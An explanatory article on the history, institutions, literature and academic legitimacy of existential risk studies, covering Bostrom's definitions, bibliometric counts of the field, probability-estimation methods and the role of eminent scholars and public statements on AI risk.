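# Building the field of existential risk studies: careers, institutions and academic legitimacy

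## What existential risk studies is and what a new research field needs

Existential risk studies is the study of events that could kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and of ways to make them less likely. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety, research on preventing harm from advanced AI systems, grew partly out of this field. The field is young and small. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, counted about 150 new documents a year and found that most of the research was done in the United States and the United Kingdom.

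### Two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), introduced the term. Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how large a group a risk threatens, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each member. A group can recover from an endurable risk or find ways to cope. A terminal one kills its victims or cripples them for good. The two scales give six boxes, for which Bostrom supplied these examples:

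| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the most obvious case, but a collapse of civilisation also counts if humanity never recovers. In Bostrom's view, a Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade would not count, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

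Probability in this scheme means the best estimate people can make at the time. Bostrom therefore listed the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because there was some concern beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. This is a reasonable rule for making decisions, but it also means that the field's list of risks depends on the state of knowledge, and that some items on it will turn out to have been impossible all along.

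Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) used it for risks that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped it. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

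A nuclear war between India and Pakistan shows how the two terms differ. Bostrom said it would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, even if it destroyed the cities attacked. But it would reach the 2008 marker for a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people.

Philosophers still argue over the narrower definition. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential risk by the share of the future's expected value (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability) that an event would destroy. They thought Bostrom's wording handled some cases badly, such as a global totalitarian state that oppresses people for a long time and then falls. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) still found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

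Bostrom argued that volcanoes, viruses and machines belong in one field because existential risks share features that defeat ordinary risk management. Nobody can learn from trial and error when the first error is final. Markets also supply too little protection, because it benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. The risk scholar Seth Baum (2009), in a review of the 2008 volume, added the practical reason that separate research communities had studied each danger alone, and researchers must study the dangers together to compare them and show which is most pressing. Baum acknowledged the objection that such breadth may lower quality, and admitted that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others. This is a serious worry for a new field, because specialists will judge it by its weakest chapter on their own subject.

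### Chronology

The field's starting date depends on how the field is defined. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, say it was founded by scientists and philosophers working during and shortly after the Second World War. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's paper. They argue that earlier writers had mostly considered one threat at a time, whereas Bostrom considered the threats together and asked what humanity would permanently lose.

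| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago |
| 1947 | The Doomsday Clock first appears on the *Bulletin*'s cover |
| 1955 | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warn in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race |
| 1957 | Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat start the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs |
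| 1983 | Carl Sagan and four colleagues publish their model of "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* |
| 2005 | Bostrom establishes the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty |
| 2008 | In July, Oxford University Press publishes *Global Catastrophic Risks* and the institute holds a four-day conference on the subject |
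| 2011 | Baum founds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens at Cambridge |
| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute opens in the United States |
| 2024–2025 | The Future of Humanity Institute and a second Oxford institute close; Cambridge adds a degree |

The post-war scientists built a magazine, a conference series and pressure groups, but they did not need to invent an academic subject, because many were physicists speaking about the consequences of physics. The people who came after 2002 were asking universities to accept a new specialism. It began outside university departments, and Bostrom described the 2002 paper, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, as a "beefed-up" version of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Three years later Bostrom had an institute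 at Oxford, and global catastrophic risk became one of its four linked research programmes, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website. Growth was slow, and in 2014 The New Republic's *The Scientists Preparing for The Apocalypse* could still list most of the world's dedicated centres in one paragraph.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's ideas into three waves, which differ in their definitions, values, ways of classifying risks and methods.

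The earliest wave of existential risk studies was transhumanist, meaning it held that humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits. Bostrom combined transhumanism with a form of utilitarianism that says the right act is the one that most increases total well-being, so creating additional happy people counts as a gain. If our local supercluster of galaxies holds 10¹³ stars and the surroundings of each can support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there in every century. On this view, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of that future, and the deaths of people now alive are a small part of the total loss. Researchers used a comparatively simple method of listing possible causes of disaster, tracing the events that would lead from each cause to catastrophe, and looking for a step that could be prevented.

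Beard and Torres think these values held the field back. Most people, including academics, do not want to colonise galaxies or become posthuman, so they are likely to find the subject absurd if that is its purpose. Beard and Torres grant that this does not show the claims to be false.

A longtermist wave followed from about 2009, with the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many came to accept longtermism, the view that protecting or improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument for this view does not depend on transhumanism. If most people who will ever live are still to be born, then most of whatever one values probably lies in the future, so even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction has a very high expected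 value. Critics reply that if the argument implies that a minute change in probability outweighs the lives of billions of people alive today, one of its premises must be wrong. Many philosophers also deny that merely possible people have any claim on us. Effective altruism brought the field money and recruits, supported existing centres and helped to found new ones.

The most recent wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Disaster researchers separate a hazard, such as a volcanic super-eruption, from the vulnerability, such as a food system that can fail everywhere at once, and from the exposure that connects them, such as dimmed sunlight around the world. A modest shock can bring down a fragile system, so a researcher who studies only the largest hazards would miss that route to catastrophe. Scholars in this wave also tend to drop the aim of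 maximising future value. Some of them hold that extinction would be bad chiefly because of the harm to the people who went through it, a view that removes most of the difference between existential risks and lesser catastrophes.

Individual scholars have moved between the waves, and all three sets of ideas remain in use, so Beard and Torres warn against treating the waves as schools or as stages that replaced one another. They place themselves in the most recent wave, so their verdicts on the other two call for a little caution. Jehn and colleagues give their account some support. In their review, they describe a similar turn from single hazards towards exposure and vulnerability. They also found a group of transhumanist papers within the literature, which they trace partly to the early researchers' own ties to transhumanism. This support is not fully independent, because Luke Kemp co-wrote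 the review and had commented on Beard and Torres's chapter.

Beard and Torres wrote the first version of their history in 2020, as colleagues within the field. Beard went on working at the Cambridge centre, while Torres became one of the field's sharpest critics and published the essay "Against Longtermism" in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021.

### What a research movement needs

Field-building is deliberate work to give a research area people, money, institutions, publications and recognition. Recognition is the hardest of these to secure with funding. Academic legitimacy means that universities, journals and established scholars accept a subject as worth studying and its researchers as competent. Established researchers can refuse to grant it, sometimes through what sociologists call boundary work, which is the effort to define who counts as a scientist in an area.

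In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross published a theory of how new research areas overcome such resistance, modelled on the study of social movements. They define a "scientific/intellectual movement" as a group that pursues a shared research programme against opposition from other scholars. Such a movement is inherently political because its success would shift posts, money and attention from some people to others. Frickel and Gross asked under what conditions a movement is likely to emerge, gain adherents, win prestige and reach some institutional stability. A field may achieve only some of these outcomes, such as gaining many adherents but very little prestige.

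Field-builders have taken an interest in the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Frickel said that scientists take comfort in a largely mistaken belief that the best new ideas drive science. He argued that a good idea is necessary but not sufficient, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. He was more modest about the theory as a recipe, which he said was "still under development". A 2014 essay, *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, is more critical. It argues that Frickel and Gross list circumstances that tend to accompany success but offer much less on how an institution or a source of money produced it in a particular case. The theory is more useful for deciding what to ask about a field than for predicting whether the field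 will succeed.

Its first condition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the main intellectual tendencies of their day. Others who share their grievance are then ready to join. For existential risk studies, the question is whether eminent scholars started the field because they were dissatisfied in this way or lent their names to something that less established people had already begun, and what the field then gained from their reputations.

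The remaining conditions affect whether a movement succeeds. A movement does better when it has access to resources, including jobs, research funding and prestige. For existential risk studies, this raises the questions of who paid for the field's posts and whether those posts could survive if a donor or university withdrew its support.

Movements also need places where their members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. Frickel and Gross call these "micromobilization contexts" and mention laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. Most universities have no department of existential risk, so it is unclear where an interested student could spend enough time with working researchers to become one.

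The last condition is framing: a movement's members must present its ideas so that they fit the concerns of people already in a discipline, including their sense of what kind of scholar they are. This looks especially hard for a subject that touches a dozen disciplines and began with ideas about posthumans and superclusters. The question is whether its researchers could describe existential risk in a way that a computer scientist, an economist or a climate scientist would recognise as part of their own work, and how much of the original subject they had to leave out.

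## How small the scholarly literature is

Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* included a chart showing that scholars had written fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles and a few other minor topics. The figures came from Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Vox later quoted Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, making the same point. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called Bostrom's complaint "a bit high-handed".

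*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the exercise with Google Scholar results from 2018 onwards. "Dung beetle" and its plural returned 1,830 results, and "human extinction" returned 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding entries that Google Scholar lists only as citations reduced the dung beetle total to 1,080, below the total for the longest risk search. But a sample of the papers reversed the order again, because all the dung beetle papers were about dung beetles and many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk.

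A count like this measures how often scholars use a phrase, so the chart is poor evidence of how much relevant research exists. It is hard to write about dung beetles without naming them, but an epidemiologist can model a terrible pandemic without mentioning human extinction. The chart also leaves out work done outside universities, and governments probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles. The chart is better evidence that few academics treat extinction as a subject in its own right, and a new field needs academics who do.

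Dung beetles are also easier to begin studying than human extinction, according to the post. A student can get some traps, follow a professor to a nearby national park and start collecting, whereas somebody who wants to study human extinction will find few classes, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods.

### A count of the whole field

For a more careful count, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, on 3 July 2024. They looked for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. The search returned 3,437 documents, but many were irrelevant because people also use "existential risk" for threats to a single patient or an industry.

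They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which measures how similar two publications are by the references they share. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) explains a drawback of simply counting shared references. A widely cited broad review links a paper to hundreds of others, most of them only loosely related to it. A specialised article that is rarely cited creates only a few links, though it may be a much better guide to the paper's topic. To correct for this, the 2016 study proposes fractional counting, which gives each reference in a paper a total weight of 1, split equally among the other papers in the set that cite it.

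As an invented example, papers A and B share two references. Not counting A, 20 papers cite the first reference and two cite the second, and B is among them in both cases. The first reference adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the strength of the link between A and B, and the second adds 1/2, or 0.5, for a total of 0.55. Most of that comes from the less-cited reference. A plain count would give 2, weighting both references equally. The choice matters in existential risk studies because so many authors cite the same few founding works that a plain count would tie together papers with little else in common.

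A paper's total link strength is the sum of its links to other papers. Each reference it shares with at least one other paper adds exactly 1, so a paper scoring below 2 shares at most one reference with all the others combined. Jehn and colleagues discarded these papers, along with documents unconnected to the main group and clusters of five or fewer. Software grouped the rest by the strength of their links. The researchers then read titles and abstracts and voted to remove eight off-topic clusters. They later dropped three small clusters with very few relevant documents, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

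| Cluster | Typical subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Foundations | Definitions, types of risk, duties to future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of human control, arms races, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, the dangers of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet |
| Governance | International institutions and law, control of climate interventions |
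| Pandemics | Past epidemics, COVID-19, how the public sees risk |
| Transhumanism | Human enhancement, including proposals to make people more moral |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after an eruption or nuclear war dims the sun |
| Risk management and mitigation | Disasters that set off other disasters, crisis planning |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in judging unfamiliar dangers |
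| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, scans for new threats |

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundations and governance dominated the first decade of the century, and work on food security began only in 2015. About a quarter of each year's documents now concern AI, with climate change a close second. That leaves little more than 100 documents a year for all other dangers, including climate change, and all the conceptual work.

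Output fell in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. COVID-19 is the most likely explanation. The pandemic cluster grew that year while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, so researchers probably set aside their usual subjects to work on the virus, inside or outside universities.

A small group writes much of this literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, have published the most. Many of the other prolific authors also work on food. A few people wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food clusters. Many of the leading authors worked at four organisations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute before it closed, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

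Researchers based in Britain or the United States produce around 60% of the output. Germany, Australia and Canada also have a substantial share, but very few authors come from outside the richer countries. About 75% of authors are men, rising to about 85% in the food cluster. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are close to balanced, and none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. The gender figures are approximate because Jehn and colleagues used software that guesses gender from first names. They attribute the imbalance partly to the field's roots in philosophy and technical subjects, where women were already scarce.

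The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* publishes more of this work than most, but only from the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* publishes only work from the AI and reasoning clusters. Almost all the field's conferences take place in Britain and the United States. Jehn and colleagues suggest starting an open-access journal, but they concede that the field may still be too small to fill one, or may do better to publish in other disciplines' journals. A dedicated journal would gather scattered work and build a pool of referees, but an article in an established journal has to satisfy specialists whose approval does more for the field's academic legitimacy.

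Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "now firmly established". They found steady growth, but their conclusion seems generous for a literature of 150 documents a year, some of which mention the subject only in passing. Five of the researchers work in the field they were measuring, two at ALLFED and three at the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this kind of research, paid for the study. Their code and data are public, so others can check the numbers.

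### What the count misses

The search looked for two phrases, so it missed research by scholars who had no reason to use them. The most striking gap is nuclear war. Scholars have studied it since 1945, long before anyone wrote of existential risk, and most of their papers have no bibliographic connection to the field, so nuclear war has no cluster of its own. The data leave out recent simulations of how a nuclear war would change the climate, and then harvests. They also leave out a paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, co-written by Florian Jehn, the lead author of the count, because it mentions neither term. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are also nearly absent, despite decades of research on both.

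The search also missed most of what researchers post online. Much technical work on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which scholarly search engines do not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Kirchner and others, who found that only a small fraction of this work had been published through traditional academic channels.

Coupling removed some relevant work too. About half of the original documents had no link to the main group, mostly because they shared too few references with it, though in some cases OpenAlex's reference lists were missing or incorrect. The excluded documents included many books and a group of critiques, among them *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, which argues that the field is too uniform. Jehn and colleagues went through the discarded documents by hand and discussed the important ones separately, but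 the method still has the weakness that it tends to exclude critics who cite different sources.

The count also includes papers that don't belong in it. Most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very dangerous, and some in the transhumanism cluster have nothing to do with the subject. So probably fewer than 1,105 documents are directly about existential or global catastrophic risk, though far more research bears on these risks.

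Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, had already tried to capture some of that wider research. They searched Scopus for dozens of phrases, including "doomsday", "end of the world" and "survival of humanity", and had found 12,635 publications by August 2018. Volunteers read titles and abstracts and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant. To be relevant, a publication had to be explicitly about a risk of roughly 10 million deaths or more, but it did not have to use the field's own terms. For example, an estimate of the chance of a deadly asteroid impact would count, but not a study of the geological traces of a past impact.

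Fifty-one volunteers assessed 10,001 publications, and 2,313 were judged relevant by at least one of them. The volunteers often disagreed about what belonged in the field's literature. Of the 5,961 publications that two or more people assessed, 1,722 were marked relevant by at least one person, but only 628 by two or more. Those 1,722 publications were judged irrelevant about as often as relevant. Readers agreed most about biotechnology and no more than average about war or ecosystem failure. They were not a random sample of the field, and eight of the 19 most active readers worked at the Cambridge centre.

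Shackelford and colleagues used these judgements to train a neural network to screen new publications. In a test, its most inclusive setting found about 96% of the relevant publications, but only 24% of those it flagged were relevant. Its strictest setting missed half of the relevant publications, and half of those it flagged were irrelevant. The program can save reviewers time, but it cannot settle what counts as relevant, because the people whose judgements it was trained on disagreed about that. The project's website, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, has offered monthly updates since June 2019.

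If two readers had agreed at the same rate across all 12,635 publications, they would have accepted about 1,300. That is close to the later count of 1,105, but the two projects used different databases, search terms and dates, so the match may be partly luck. Shackelford and colleagues disputed Bostrom's dung-beetle comparison and called the literature "voluminous". Both descriptions can be right, because there seem to be about a thousand core publications, surrounded by a very large body of research by people who mostly do not think of themselves as studying existential risk.

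### What a thin tradition does to research

Journals need referees who know a subject well but had no part in the work under review. Such referees are hard to find when a handful of people wrote most of the literature. Jehn and colleagues thanked Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors in their data, for comments on drafts, and Denkenberger has worked at ALLFED, the lead author's organisation. Asking experts for advice is not improper, and two anonymous referees also reviewed the paper. In a larger field, though, it would have been easier to find expert readers who were neither colleagues nor subjects of the study.

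The literature also rests on very few texts. By citations and by OpenAlex's relevance score, the most prominent are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Ćirković, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Work in most of the clusters links back to these foundational texts, probably to borrow their definitions. Most of the research on food after a catastrophe builds on two articles from 2015, and Denkenberger co-wrote both. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* names three recent books on these risks, and SJ Beard of the Cambridge centre co-edited two of them. Because the literature depends on so few authors, a doubtful assumption in one early work can spread through a line of research before anyone tests it.

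The small size of the literature affects methods most, and the clearest example is the estimation of probabilities. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various existential hazards are. They informally rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the scarce evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much the results help with policy and communication).

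| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and very simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map the ways a system can fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also model how causes depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
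| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best methods are hard for small groups to use, and existential risk studies consists largely of small groups. The easiest methods are the weakest. One is the doomsday argument, which treats our place in human history as a random draw. A random draw is unlikely to fall in the first 5% of anything, so more than 5% of human history is probably over, and our future is probably less than 19 times as long as our past. Arguments of this type have produced incompatible estimates. One author put the chance that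 humanity will not last another 5,100 years below 2.5%, while another put the chance that it will not last another century at 20%.

Simple models built on real data can do just as badly. Two sets of authors estimated the chance that research on making influenza more dangerous would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the probability that safety measures then fail, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Multiplication compounds disagreements, so two estimates that differ by a factor of about 3,200 at each of two steps can differ by a factor of about ten million in the result. Part of the difficulty is deciding what past accidents imply about the future. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who produced one of the estimates, argued that estimates based on old records must allow for rising safety standards.

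Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI did so. Opinion can be respectable evidence if researchers collect it carefully, and a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably. Hardly any of the people who published estimates reported doing this. Beard and colleagues think the reasons were largely reputational, because an author who admits uncertainty looks less credible and one who sets out each step of the reasoning is easier to prove wrong.

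Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept repeating weak figures when better ones existed. Many in the field cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate of existential risk, but its author never published it, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online. In a larger field, another researcher would probably have caught this quickly.

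Specialists from other disciplines could supply the missing scrutiny, but some of them are afraid to. David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked experts on infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. At first they tended to reject the idea. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason it could not happen, and to think through what properties such a disease would need. After that, all but one stopped calling it impossible, and their judgements were reasonably close. They still refused to be quoted, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. The field needs outside experts to improve its estimates, but they keep their distance while it looks disreputable, so its lack of academic legitimacy persists.

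Beard and colleagues recommend structured questioning of experts, particularly the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, people with extreme views have to defend them, and everyone may revise their answers. In 2020 nobody had yet used this technique to quantify existential risk. The field has made a little progress since then, and Jehn and colleagues mention a large forecasting tournament on global risks that began in 2022.

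Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that a probability means little until the researcher specifies how severe the event has to be. The chance of a nuclear war, for example, is much higher than the chance of one that ends civilisation, and estimating the first provides only part of what is needed to estimate the second. Baum also concluded that better analyses would require large investments, so better technique will not be enough on its own.

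### Older literatures next door

A defender of the field could reply that the small number of core publications matters little, because existential risk studies can draw on climate science, epidemiology and the physics of nuclear winter. Those subjects already have large literatures, plenty of referees and tested methods. On this view, a thousand core publications might be enough.

Beard and colleagues gave their highest rating to the method of adapting large scientific models, such as those for pandemic influenza, the climate and the paths of asteroids. The scholars who had done this most thoroughly came from outside existential risk studies. For a single hazard with a long scientific record, the older discipline that studies it is usually the better place to look.

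Borrowing from older disciplines works less well for questions specific to existential risk. Most large models, including the climate models used by the UN's climate panel, were not built to study catastrophes, so a catastrophic result shows up as an outlier, and scientists dispute whether to take it seriously or dismiss it as a failure of the model. Only people who understand a model deeply can adapt it safely, and they may know little about what would make a disaster permanent. AI has no long record of past disasters, which helps explain why every estimate in the 2020 review relied on opinion. No older discipline compares the risks from volcanoes, viruses and AI, and the need for that comparison was one of the main reasons for creating the field.

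The older literatures help only if researchers connect with them, and judging by the citation data, they often don't. The literature on nuclear war is one of the oldest, but it is barely linked to the field. Climate change is better connected, but Jehn and colleagues think their climate cluster consists mostly of work on climate by existential risk researchers, with much less work on existential risk by climate researchers. Only two documents in that cluster address what an existential risk from climate change would be. One defines it by temperature, treating warming of more than 5°C as worse than catastrophic. The other includes threats to the survival of a single person or community, which Bostrom's definition would exclude.

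## How eminent scholars lent the subject their reputations

Outsiders usually judge a research area by its results, but existential risk studies has few to show. The catastrophes it studies have not happened, and their absence does not prove that anyone prevented them. Outsiders who lack the time or expertise to check its arguments will probably ask who takes them seriously.

A respected scholar's support can lead people to listen to an argument they would otherwise have ignored. A university then finds it easier to host a centre, because a colleague its administrators trust has vouched for the subject. The centre can advertise jobs, which attract researchers who would not have risked their careers on a subject with no employers. The scholar's support does not make the original argument any better, and the process can stall at any point.

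### Parfit and Rees

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second war adds only the last 1% of the population to the death toll, but Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was much worse than the step from peace to the first. If the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation, only the second war would destroy the whole human future.

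*S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a Hear This Idea article based on a podcast interview, includes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's rough estimate of how long humanity's future might be. The estimate assumes that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years. Nobody can check either probability. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but he does assume that the survivors would recover and that the lives and achievements of future people matter.

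Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* brought at least one researcher into the field, though Parfit founded no institute. SJ Beard read the book as a doctoral student and wrote a thesis on population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes and qualities of life. Parfit had made the topic respectable enough for a thesis, but others considered it a dead end for a new PhD. The Future of Humanity Institute happened to be hiring in that area, and Beard got the job and soon moved to the Cambridge centre.

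Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and later president of the Royal Society, lent the subject a different kind of authority. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at no better than even. One person's opinion is among the weaker ways of estimating such a risk, but readers could not easily dismiss a scientist of his standing as a crank.

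### The appeal to Cambridge's standing

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. As Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Tallinn thought an accident involving AI was as likely a cause of his own death as heart disease or cancer. Price told the University of Cambridge that it was intriguing to hear this from someone "with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry". Tallinn's reputation thus won the attention of Price, whose own reputation later won the attention of others.

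Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in spring 2012 they began planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) described telling Rees that people regarded some of the centre's proposed subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, since a bad reputation might be keeping serious risks from getting the attention they deserved. The founders decided that the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight", using the names of Cambridge and the centre's distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable. Researchers could then work out which of those risks needed attention and which they could safely ignore. If the centre only ever endorsed subjects, it would soon lose most of its credibility.

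Frickel and Gross's theory raises the question of whether eminent scholars started this movement or joined it later. At Cambridge, they mostly joined it later. Rees had been writing about catastrophic risks for a decade, but Bostrom's institute was already seven years old, and Price came to the subject through Tallinn.

In January 2013, Price, a Cambridge professor, published his essay about the taxi ride in The New York Times, which had a much larger audience than LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. The LessWrong post *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* reported that the essay contained nothing new for the forum's regular readers, but the poster was pleased to see the subject getting more mainstream attention.

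Distinguished academics became advisers to the centre, and in 2015 it won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on extreme technological risks. In an interview for the foundation, the centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said that the economist Partha Dasgupta and the conservation scientist Bill Sutherland had guided its work on the loss of species. They therefore contributed expertise as well as their names. The centre later gained permanent posts, but Tallinn also gave it money, so it is hard to say how much of its progress came from reputation alone.

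### *Superintelligence* and the 2023 statement

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways its makers had not foreseen and could not stop. Academic presses ask outside scholars to assess manuscripts, so the imprint gave sceptical readers some assurance that his argument was more than science fiction. The book became a bestseller. Praise from Rees and recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk brought it readers whom an academic monograph would seldom reach, though machine-learning researchers took longer to persuade.

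In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

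Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) also mentions discussions of existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street. All of this happened before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. ChatGPT's release six months before the statement had already made AI a political subject, so the signatures were not the only cause of governments' interest. But von der Leyen would probably not have quoted the statement if only the staff of a small non-profit had signed it.

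The signatures did not persuade the editors of *Nature*, who in June 2023 told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harm AI was already doing. Price replied that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley.

Price's main argument was that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and treated that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to set the danger aside, and they must be extremely confident that it is not real. An obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if somebody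 claimed it could do enough harm. Price answered that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Critics dispute those probabilities too. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters are presenting speculation as measurement. Support from eminent people cannot answer that objection, especially when other eminent people disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected their warnings, and Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides. Disagreement among leading experts is a good reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular policy.

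### The Lifeboat Foundation

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, the year of Bostrom's paper, to protect humanity from existential risks. The foundation became known for its very large advisory boards. In November 2011 the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) announced that the scientist Stephen Wolfram had become its 1,600th adviser. By then it had 38 sub-boards and 26 programmes with names such as BioShield and NanoShield. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page has since put the total at more than 3,000 advisers, including five Nobel laureates. Four of the laureates won for literature or economics. Two of the five have died and now belong to an "Advisory Memorial Board".

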